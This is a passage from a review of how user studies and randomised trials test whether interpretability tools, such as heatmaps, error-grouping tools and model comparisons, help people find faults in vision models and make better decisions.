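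An engineer looking for a fault does not have a list of eight options to choose from. The network also contained four trojans with secret triggers, which the researchers later used in an open contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both compared the faulty network with a clean one.

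One of them, TextCAVs, produces something close to a list, in words, of the differences between two networks. It takes a large vocabulary from a language model and estimates how strongly each network's score for a class responds to each word. It then ranks the words by how much this response differs between the two networks and shows the top five for each class. It provides some of the best evidence that comparing two models can expose a fault nobody had described in advance.

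The contest was easier than the engineer's problem in some ways. The people guessing had developed the tools themselves. They knew that four trojans existed and apparently knew which wrong label each one produced, so they didn't have to search a thousand classes. They also had a clean network for comparison, whereas the engineer can't assume that either A or B is free of faults.

### Picking the better of two models

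The closest precedent for judging a difference list is a task where people choose between two models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes this task as one of four ways to test explanations and traces it to a 2016 study by Ribeiro and colleagues. Participants see explanations for two models that score about equally well on test data, one of which has a planted fault. The researchers count how often participants choose the model without the fault.

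Like the engineer, participants in this task must choose between two models when accuracy doesn't settle the choice. The researchers know which choice is right, and they could replace the explanations with a difference list without changing the rest of the task. But participants who know that exactly one model is faulty only have to decide which looks worse. The engineer might have two sound models or two faulty ones, and could reject a good model because its grids look strange.

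The results also depend on which examples people see. Idahl and colleagues complain that researchers often show only examples affected by the fault, which makes an explanation look more useful than it would be in practice. In a text classification example, they removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from the training data, and the resulting model did no better than chance on reviews with that word. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected. At that rate, someone who read 20 randomly chosen explanations would have about an even chance of seeing an affected one. A fair test of a difference list should likewise show people the whole list, or the part the tool would show them in real use, not just the entry about the planted fault.

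Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, set a version of the task with images. One model detected buses and trains. The other was supposed to do the same, but was trained on wrongly labelled images and in effect detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 photographs with both models' predictions and confidence. They then said which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs, and answered three questions about which model a company should use at a station.

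All 43 participants had some experience with machine learning. Those without explanations answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The others saw heatmaps either only during the 32 examples or throughout. The researchers also used simple rules to make artificial heatmaps that revealed the right answer to anyone who worked out the rules.

| Type of heatmap | During the examples only | Throughout |
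|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial, containing the answer | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these scores differed significantly from 67.8% after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that heatmaps don't help, because each group had only about six people. The published margins of error are around 10 percentage points, which matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Answers from the same person are usually correlated, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, and the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

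The artificial heatmaps are more informative. Someone who understood them could have answered every question about a photograph correctly, but the people who had them throughout still got about a quarter of the answers wrong and interpreted the highlighting in different ways. Five of the 12 people who saw artificial heatmaps wrote that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six who saw no explanations. Their choices were not significantly better, so recognising a fault may not be enough for people to act on it.

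### Faults that nobody planted

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied errors that a model makes on its own. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then used two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar-looking test images with many errors. Each tool produced four groups for each of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, the researchers made another 20 groups by randomly picking images in which the model had missed the object.

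Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing where the groups came from. Each group appeared as 20 photographs, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. The students wrote a hypothesis about what kind of photograph the model did badly on, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

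To check a hypothesis, let D be all the test images that contain the object, and let Φ be the ones among them that fit the student's description. The performance gap is

gap = (share of D that the model gets right) − (share of Φ that it gets right)

Johnson and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was larger than 0.2. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model finds skis in 70% of all photographs that contain them, and a student writes that it misses skis when people are carrying them. If it finds them in 16 of 40 such photographs, its accuracy is 40%, the gap is 0.3 and the hypothesis counts as correct. If it finds them in 24 of the 40, the gap is 0.1 and the hypothesis counts as wrong, even though the model does somewhat worse on these photographs.

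The photographs had no labels for carried skis or anything else the students might mention. The researchers therefore used CLIP to rank the images by how well they fitted each hypothesis, then checked the top results by hand and kept up to 40 matches for each. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the rest. With samples this small, some hypotheses near the threshold were probably misclassified. For example, the margin of error for 16 successes out of 40 is about 15 percentage points.

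About half of the 136 hypotheses were correct. The share was 35% for groups of random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, but the order of the three stayed the same when the researchers tried other thresholds.

The hypotheses that nobody could check might weaken this result, but they probably don't overturn it. Judging from the published percentages and standard errors, they include roughly 16 of the 60 hypotheses for Domino and nine of the 60 for random errors. Even if all 16 were wrong and all nine were right, Domino would still lead by about 53% to 45%.

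### Why a tidy group can mislead

The students found the tools' groups easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs in a group from either tool and about nine in a random group. How many photographs a description fitted did not predict whether it was correct, although developers of such tools have often treated a description that fits nearly the whole group as a sign of success. For the two tools, the number of matching photographs had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the tools' groups overall.

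Johnson and colleagues suspect that this comes from the way such tools choose their images. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, and the model misses the giraffe in 60 of them. If it also misses 30% of all giraffes, fences make no difference and the gap is zero. But a tool that selects similar images with many errors could collect 16 of those 60 failures and only four successes. A student who sees a fence in all 20 photographs and a red border around the 16 failures then wrongly concludes that the model does worse when giraffes are behind fences.

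Difference lists carry a similar risk because tools select images for a grid that are extreme in some way. For example, a grid may consistently show fenced animals that model A places close together and model B does not, but this doesn't show which model makes more mistakes on fenced animals in general.

The students also disagreed with one another. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the tools' groups, such as a PlaneSpot group that everyone realised was about broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they wrote three different hypotheses. Two engineers who read the same difference list could therefore reach different conclusions about the same models. Johnson and colleagues point out that a team could use this variety by discussing several candidate hypotheses and testing them.

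Their measure is easy to adapt to a choice between models. If the hypothesis is that A does worse than B on animals behind fences, the gap is B's accuracy on such photographs minus A's. If B got 34 of 40 right and A got 22, the gap would be 0.3. Researchers could then compare the share of correct hypotheses between engineers who have a difference list and engineers who have only the folder of disagreements.

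### Testing a hypothesis while forming it

The students could not check their ideas, and several wanted to see more images. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool built around such checks. A user types a topic such as "stop sign". The tool finds matching images in a collection of five billion and runs the model on them, and the user marks some of the results as pass, fail or off topic. The tool then looks for images similar to the failures, so the user can narrow the topic to what causes them. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics. Users of AdaVision discovered that Google's commercial object detector misses stop signs partly covered in snow.

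Gao and colleagues had 40 people with graduate-level training look for a model's failures in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes each. Participants used the full tool in one round. In the other, they used a simpler version that searched only by the words of the topic and ignored earlier failures. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two distinct faults with it, but only one did with the simpler version. Both versions let people search and see results immediately, so the comparison shows the value of the steering and suggestions, but not of interactive testing itself.

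The researchers also compared topics from AdaVision with descriptions from Domino by measuring how often two image classifiers failed on new images that fitted them. The table shows the failure rates.

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Just the object, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

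ViT-H/14 did 27 percentage points worse on AdaVision's topics than on plain descriptions of the object, so on average these topics would pass a threshold of 0.2, while Domino's would fall far short. This seems to clash with the 73% that Johnson's students achieved with Domino. One likely reason is that software wrote the descriptions here. The table excludes those of Domino's descriptions that were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or left out the object, which made up between a third and three fifths of the total, depending on the version. Another likely reason is that both classifiers were strong, so Domino had few errors to group. The comparison also favours AdaVision somewhat, because the researchers used the five topics with the most failures for each object, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects.

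Users' discoveries also helped fix the model. The researchers trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images from the AdaVision topics, and its accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training on 600 ordinary images of the same objects raised accuracy on the topics to only 82.5%, so a little under half of the improvement came from targeting the faults.

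AdaVision uses only images and the model's outputs, not its internals. An engineer can get these for any model, so AdaVision is one of the simpler methods that a difference list would have to outperform. The two could also be combined, with topics taken from the list instead of from GPT-3.

More recent tools go further towards checking hypotheses. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users edit groups of errors and create new groups. Experts used it to examine 13 groups of errors from a car detector. One expert noticed snow in some images and built a group of snowy scenes to test whether snow caused the errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a method that checks hypotheses automatically. It generates hypotheses, scores from 0 to 1 how strongly each detected or missed object fits them, and looks for hypotheses where errors rise steadily with the score. This should prevent the mistake about giraffes, because the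 check includes fenced animals that the model detected correctly as well as those it missed.

Four practitioners compared *HiBug2* (2025), another tool that groups errors, with its predecessor and said whether they preferred it on coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience. None of these criteria measures whether a hypothesis is correct, and the results from Johnson's students are a good reason not to treat coherence as a substitute for correctness.

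### Planted or natural faults

Researchers who plant a fault can count how many people miss it. In Two4Two, they had planted a colour bias, so they could tell that 41% of participants with the baseline grid failed to recognise that colour mattered. The 73% for Domino is the share of hypotheses that were correct. The share of faults found is unknown, because nobody knows how many faults that model had. An engineer who writes three correct hypotheses about B but misses the fault that matters could still make a bad decision.

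When researchers plant a fault, they also know its cause. With other faults, the cause can be unclear. For example, a model might do much worse on snowy photographs because of poor light rather than snow, and collecting more photographs of snow might then fix very little.

The main drawback of planted faults is that they may be too obvious. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's answer, which could make the trojan much easier to find than a real fault. The sticker triggers worked at least 92% of the time, and few natural cues are so reliable. Idahl and colleagues add that if a fault looks unnatural, people can spot it in the raw data without an explanation. A tool might then seem useless only because the baseline group had already noticed something odd.

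Casper and colleagues don't conclude that a tool that fails on planted faults will certainly fail on real ones, since their benchmark has only 12 trojans and depends on multiple-choice questions. Their task was also harder in one respect than the one Johnson's students faced. The tools had to reveal triggers without any photographs that contained them, while the students were shown the model's errors marked with red borders. The two sets of scores therefore can't show whether planted or natural faults are easier to find.

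As a compromise suggested by the film reviews, researchers could train two copies of a vision model on the same photographs, but omit photographs of certain animals behind fences from one copy's training set. They would know what the fault was and which copy had it, and they could measure its size by comparing the two copies' performance on new photographs. Nothing in the images would look artificial. RSVC's results barely changed when Kondapaneni and colleagues left waterbirds out of a bird model's training, so faults of this kind may be much harder to find with a difference list than a pink square is.

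## Randomised trials of decisions made with explanations

An engineer may switch to model B despite finding a fault in it, or may be right to keep model A even after finding no fault in B. To learn whether a difference list improves this choice, researchers have to compare choices made with and without the list. They can't have the same engineer make the same choice both ways, because the second time the engineer already knows their first answer.

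Comparing engineers who chose to use the list with engineers who didn't would be misleading, because those who chose it may be more careful and spend longer on the errors. Their good decisions would then make a worthless tool look useful. Random assignment spreads careful and careless engineers across both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The difference in results between the groups is then an estimate of the tool's behavioural value.

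In most trials of explanations, a model makes a prediction about one image, such as a diagnosis, and a person then makes the final decision. The prediction can help a lot on its own, so the trial should compare people who get the prediction and an explanation with people who get only the prediction. If one group got a prediction with a heatmap and the other got nothing, any benefit from the prediction would be wrongly attributed to the heatmap. For the engineer, the table of error rates and the folder of disagreements take the place of the prediction, so both groups should have them.

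### Guessing ages from photographs

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a trial of this kind in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. People and models can both do this, but not very well, and they often disagree. Each group had about 83 workers, and each worker made ten guesses.

All groups that saw predictions saw them from the same model, and only the heatmap varied. The good heatmaps came from that model and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. The faulty heatmaps came from another model, trained on photographs in which the background brightness indicated the person's age. They often marked the background. The random heatmaps were placebo explanations, with coloured blobs near the edge of the picture.

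| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a cartoon robot | 8.0 |
| Prediction as a range of ages | 8.0 |

After adjusting for differences between people and between photographs, Chu and colleagues estimated that the prediction alone reduced the error by 1.8 years, and the prediction with a good heatmap by 2.2 years. None of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the prediction-only group. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of 0.4 years. The robot did as well as the good heatmap, although it contained no information about the model.

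Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses stayed to the model's prediction. Neither faulty nor random heatmaps reduced trust significantly. Participants also rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed, giving the good heatmaps 5.4 out of 7, the faulty ones 5.1 and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the random heatmaps located the face poorly, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

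Heatmaps didn't protect people from bad predictions either. For photographs where the person guessed well and the model did badly, seeing the prediction increased the error by 1.1 years, with or without a good heatmap. This result is rough because the researchers sorted the guesses by accuracy, which the prediction had already influenced.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help professionals notice a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

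Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They assessed six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points.

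| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians gained 4.4 points from the standard model with heatmaps and 2.9 points without them. That leaves 1.5 points for the heatmaps, and the margins of error of the two gains overlap widely.

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss, but the interval rules out a full recovery. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", which is a little stronger than the interval allows.

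University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmap marked areas of low bone density. To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap marked bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, nearly 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased.

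### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest benefit, from a trial at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers there inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Each worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from a model. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect.

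Because most boards were sound, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of board equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of defective boards rejected + share of sound boards approved)

Workers with only the score reached 88.6%, and workers with the heatmap reached 96.3%. The standard error of the difference was 2.2 points, so the true gain is probably between 3 and 12. Workers with heatmaps caught about 26 of the 28 defects, compared with 23 for the others, and took no longer. The analysis covers 48 workers and leaves out six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, but the result held with them included.

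The model alone scored 95.6%. Its published rates imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and wrongly flagging three sound boards. Workers without heatmaps rejected 6.5% of its correct predictions, or about 13 boards each, so they would have done better by accepting all its predictions. Workers with heatmaps rejected 1.4%, or about three boards each. Both groups corrected most of the model's five mistakes (86.4% without heatmaps and 96.9% with them), a difference of about half a board per worker.

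So the heatmaps helped mainly by persuading people to accept good advice. Senoner and colleagues had not told the workers how accurate the model was. Telling them might have produced much of the same gain, so a comparison group that knew the model's accuracy would have been a harder test for the heatmaps.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for radiologists who saw only a score and 83.8% for those who also saw a heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions. The entire gain came from fewer false alarms on the 43 X-rays without lesions, about 10 per radiologist with the heatmap and 14 without it.

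### Dermatologists who saw the same images again

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used more detailed explanations than heatmaps. Their model named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined where it found them. The 116 clinicians diagnosed the same images of melanomas and harmless moles in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked unaided in the first round, with the model's diagnosis in the second, and with both the diagnosis and its explanation in the third.

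Participants' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% in the first round to 72.3% in the second, when they saw the model's diagnosis, and to 73.2% in the third, when they also saw its explanation. Only the first increase was significant. Between the second and third rounds, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while software or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They scored 79.9% with only the model's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also had the explanation. The difference is significant but amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this experiment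 succeeded because the model was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and participants didn't have to rate their trust and confidence as they went.

Neither experiment randomly assigned people to explanations. Everyone saw the plain diagnosis first and the explained one later, and no group saw the plain diagnosis twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task, or at using a system, without remembering any images. The doctors also looked at more points on the screen when there was an explanation, so some of the gain could come from closer looking, which a placebo explanation could also prompt.

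This design is common. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans in three successive conditions. They scored 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not significant.

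### Changed decisions and better decisions

An explanation can change a decision without improving it. Where every answer is right or wrong, the effect on the number of right answers is

improvement = wrong answers put right − right answers spoiled

Both terms can be large while the difference between them is close to zero, so a trial that finds no effect on accuracy doesn't show that people ignored the explanation. In the 2024 experiment, dermatologists agreed with the model 2.4 percentage points more often when its predictions came with explanations, a significant increase, but their accuracy hardly changed.

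Senoner and colleagues' figures can be separated into cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, which helps show what kind of change an explanation causes.

| How often people followed the model | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, model right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers, model wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists, model right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
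| Radiologists, model wrong | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers became better at telling good predictions from bad ones, while the radiologists mostly just followed the model more. The radiologists still gained, because the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. On average, each radiologist got about 4.4 more answers right by following correct predictions and lost about 0.3 by following wrong ones. If they behaved the same way with a different model, the heatmaps would reduce the number of right answers only if that model was wrong more than 58% of the time. The threshold would be 50% for a heatmap that made people follow all predictions more often, right or wrong.

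An explanation that only persuades people to agree with the model will raise accuracy in any trial where the model is fairly good. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because all the advice participants saw was correct. Agreeing more often could only make them more accurate, and the study couldn't show whether they would have accepted bad advice just as readily.

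Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of decision quality. Whether more trust is good or harmful depends on whether the model deserves it. When the dermatologists' trust went up, their agreement with the model's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase could be due to chance, but one would hope for explanations to reduce such agreement. Similarly, if an engineer says that a difference list made them trust model B, the researchers still don't know whether B was the right choice.

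### Why some trials find a benefit and others don't

These results disagree less than they seem to. In all these comparisons, people did at least slightly better with explanations from the model that made the predictions than with predictions alone, though the size of the gain and whether it was significant varied. The two dermatology experiments, with gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points, are easily compatible. The factory result does differ, since heatmaps there removed about two thirds of the workers' balanced error, while good heatmaps in the age experiment removed about 5% of the error.

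The most likely reason is that the factory workers could check the heatmap. It marked a component, which they could compare with the same component on the faultless board. When a heatmap marks the eyes on a face, the viewer still has to judge the person's age from them. Participants in Chu and colleagues' study said they had looked at the marked areas, including wrinkles, but this didn't improve their guesses. In the pneumonia example, the heatmap accurately showed what the model was using, but a clinician needed several steps of reasoning to see why that was a problem.

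Expertise seems to matter less. When Senoner and colleagues had online workers with no previous experience inspect the circuit boards, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers.

The difficulty of the task limits how much any explanation can help. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a missing component, but a photograph may not contain enough information to tell a 50-year-old from a 58-year-old. The age task still left some room for improvement, since a simple decision tree that combined people's guesses with the model's predictions had an average error of 7.1 years, compared with 8.4 for the guesses themselves.

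The trials also differed in how accurate the model was. The factory model was right 97.5% of the time, so workers gained by trusting it more. Chu and colleagues chose photographs so that earlier human guesses beat the model on half of them, which left much less to gain from agreeing with it. Agreeing with Jabbour's biased models did harm.

The same trial can also look like a success or a failure depending on the outcome measured. If Senoner and colleagues had measured only how many lesions the radiologists found, the heatmaps would have seemed to have no effect. If Chanda and colleagues had measured only trust in their 2024 trial, the explanations would have looked like a clear success. These trials differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't prove them. A researcher could test the idea about checking by running the factory task with and without the photograph of the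 faultless board.

### Choosing video frames to improve a model

Only one of these experiments comes close to an engineer's work. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, asked 20 employees of a large technology company to find video frames on which a vision model made mistakes, which an engineer would then label and add to the training data. About a third had used machine learning for vision tasks, and the others included designers and project managers.

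The videos showed a hospital construction site. One model detected workers, another classified them by how large they appeared, and a third classified the camera's zoom level. All were more than 90% accurate. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups of ten. The baseline group searched the frames with a query language, and a researcher helped them write the queries. The other group could do the same, but also had two visualisations. One plotted several models' predictions along the video's timeline. The other plotted one model's scores against another's, so that frames on which they disagreed stood out. If only one of two models detected a worker in a frame, at least one of them had to be wrong.

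Participants had 20 minutes for each of two models. The researchers sorted the suspected causes of the errors into 11 patterns, such as motion blur or poor light. The averages per person below are calculated from the published averages per pattern.

| | Baseline | With visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Frames found, size classifier | 7.0 | 22.3 |
| Error patterns found, size classifier | 4.0 | 6.2 |
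| Frames found, worker detector | 15.9 | 35.7 |
| Error patterns found, worker detector | 4.7 | 7.0 |

The large difference in frames probably overstates the benefit. Neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical, and Song and colleagues think the timeline helped people collect runs of similar images. Forty frames of the same blurred worker may improve a model little more than five would. The number of patterns, which rose by about half, is a better measure. The paper gives no significance test for either count, and with ten people per group the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

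The visualisations clearly seem to have changed which frames people chose, but nobody retrained the models, so it is unknown whether people chose better ones. Song and colleagues considered including a few rounds of training but decided that this would make the 90-minute sessions too tiring. They could have trained the models afterwards on each person's frames and compared the results on new video. They also did not check whether the suspected causes were real. When Johnson's students wrote hypotheses about a detector's errors, about half were wrong.

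The visualisations used only the models' outputs and showed nothing about their internal concepts, so in that respect they resemble the folder of disagreements more than the difference list. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the engineer's baseline is already useful, which raises the standard a difference list has to meet.

### From single predictions to a whole model

A radiologist can accept or overrule each prediction separately, but an engineer who chooses between models A and B gets all of the chosen model's predictions, on every photograph that users send. The main benefit in the Siemens factory came from accepting good advice case by case, which has no direct equivalent in the engineer's choice. A difference list doesn't recommend either model, so the engineer has to work out what each difference means for the product. None of the trials with professionals tested that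 kind of reasoning.

The engineer has one advantage over Jabbour's clinicians, who saw only three cases with biased predictions. Marked bone in a single X-ray is easy to dismiss, but the same marking in 20 X-rays of elderly patients is much more suspicious, and a list that gathers such images into one grid could make the pattern visible. But the participants in Adebayo's 2022 experiment were judging a model as a whole, and heatmaps alone still didn't lead them to reject the faulty one.

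The sizes of these effects don't carry over to engineers choosing between models, so a gain of 7.7 points on circuit boards can't be used to predict how many engineers will choose the right one. The ways the explanations failed are more likely to carry over, since engineers can also be persuaded by output they haven't checked, or look at the right region without seeing what follows from it. The effect on engineers will also be harder to measure, because an engineer comparing two models makes one decision, while each radiologist made 50 in one sitting.

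Chu and colleagues gave one group a description of the whole model. To write it, they went through 200 heatmaps by hand and counted which parts of the face the model relied on. They told participants that the most important areas were around the eyes and any lines on the face, followed by the mouth and nose, and reminded them of this with every photograph. These participants saw no predictions, but their adjusted error was 1.2 years lower than that of people with no help. Individual heatmaps without predictions had no significant effect.

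The summary may have worked as a tip about how to guess ages, and no group had both the summary and the predictions, so it is unknown how much the summary adds to the predictions. But the contrast is encouraging for explanations of whole models, provided that someone turns them into a few usable sentences. The researchers did that before the participants arrived, whereas an engineer given a difference list would have to do it alone.

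## Observation of engineers and reports from real use

An engineer working alone who has to turn a difference list into a few usable sentences may never check whether those sentences are true. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners how they would decide whether a vision model was ready for release. Most had ideas about what was wrong with the model, but only three described a way to test such an idea before trying to fix the fault.

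The 18 participants came from 17 companies and public organisations. Their experience with vision models ranged from a few projects to more than four years. In the interview scenario, each participant had to take over from an intern who had trained a model to name rooms for blind people and then left. The training pictures were bright, professional images from the web, while the users would take ordinary photographs at home. The researchers had also built in other problems, such as living rooms with bed-like sofas, which the model mistook for bedrooms.

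Participants usually began with the confusion matrix, a table that shows which classes the model mistakes for which. Most then turned to the most common mistakes, though two experienced people preferred to start with the rarest. Few looked for faults that had not yet caused errors. Three quarters of those with moderate or high experience of vision models discussed such faults only when prompted. Only two people worried about natural changes such as darker photographs, although the scenario contained strong hints about them.

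No participant had a precise way to judge how serious a fault was. One participant wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people's safety was at stake, another would leave the threshold to the business, and a third would compare the model with how often people agree. It is therefore hard to predict what a difference list would change, since an engineer with no fixed standard for release could see the same grid and either delay the release or merely find it interesting.

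Participants used almost no explanations other than heatmaps. Some searched the heatmaps for irrelevant cues, and experienced participants also judged from their general shape whether the model had overfitted its training images. Others looked at a few as a final check or showed them to clients. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." Hardly anyone used tools from research papers, and Balayn and colleagues say this was mainly because participants didn't know about them. The interviews also showed that engineers retrain a model many times and want to compare each version with earlier ones, including what it responds to. Few practical tools help with this, but difference lists could.

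Some engineers already compare models with heatmaps. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners who use heatmaps at work. One used them to judge how robust a model was, but had time to check only a few "major" classes. The practitioners also complained that nobody can tell from a few bad examples whether they show "a real pattern or merely subtle noise", and that no measure shows how much of the dataset a problem affects. A difference list would not resolve either complaint, because a grid of nine images doesn't show how many of the product's photographs contain the pattern.

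### Watching people look for faults

People may work differently from how they say they would, so Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners an hour each with a working model that recognised ten species of bird (*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*). As in the interviews, the practitioners had to say whether a company could release the model.

The researchers had planted faults through their choice of training images. Every Gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus and no other species did, so the model relied on the cactus and made mistakes when there wasn't one. It also learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true of the males but not of the yellow females. The model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but this fault caused no errors because the test images had water too.

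Participants could look at heatmaps, a confusion matrix, notes on what an expert would look for, and a ranked list of features described in words. Online workers had named the features by looking at what the heatmaps highlighted. For each feature, such as "cactus", the list showed how often the model used it and how often the model was right when it did. This is probably the closest thing to a difference list that anyone has watched engineers use on a vision model, though it described only one model.

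Participants found an average of 3.5 faults, and some experienced participants found as many as seven. A fault scored one point if the person also proposed a suitable correction and half a point otherwise. The average is probably inflated, because the researchers went through four particular failures with everyone after a period of free exploration, and people rarely thought of faults that caused no errors until someone prompted them. The published charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults. More importantly, the study had no group without explanations, so nobody knows how many faults people would have found using only the confusion matrix and the photographs.

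The word list was most useful as a quick overview. Five participants scanned it and noticed that cactus and water are odd things to recognise a bird by. Ideally, a difference list would also show readers problems they had not suspected but could recognise. Although the model had only ten classes, some participants found the number of entries in the word list overwhelming and asked for a shorter list of likely problems. Others were drawn to interesting features that occurred in very few images. Two participants suggested that the program group similar image regions automatically, which is roughly what concept tools do.

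Most wrong conclusions came from checking too little. Some people formed a hypothesis from a handful of heatmaps and immediately proposed a correction for a fault that didn't exist. One decided that the model relied too heavily on colour and took images of several species as confirmation, without working out which colours and species the problem involved. Others assumed that whatever the model used in correctly classified images must be right, an assumption that would hide the merganser fault completely. Only two people asked how the program computed the heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighting might be noisy. Balayn and colleagues compare this to the misuse of explanations described in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), which studied data scientists using two other tools.

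Experience helped people find faults but didn't make them more open to new kinds of explanation. Most of the experienced participants kept to the heatmaps they already knew, while beginners tried more types but often didn't know where to start. Hearing how other participants had used the explanations was enough to help those who were stuck. A short demonstration could therefore greatly affect how well a tool seems to work.

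Participants proposed specific corrections. Five suggested adding classes, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks. Nobody retrained the model, so we don't know whether any of the corrections would have worked.

### What keeps engineers from using a tool

*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) examines an earlier obstacle, getting practitioners to adopt an interpretability method at all. It reports a study of 18 practitioners at one large technology company who worked with text. Their tasks varied, but they ran into nearly identical difficulties. They struggled to formulate the problem that a method was supposed to solve, they depended on colleagues during an investigation, and teams worked in different ways. The study calls self-described experts "perpetual intermediates", who still benefit from regular teaching about the methods. None of these difficulties seems specific to text,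 though engineers who work with images may face others.

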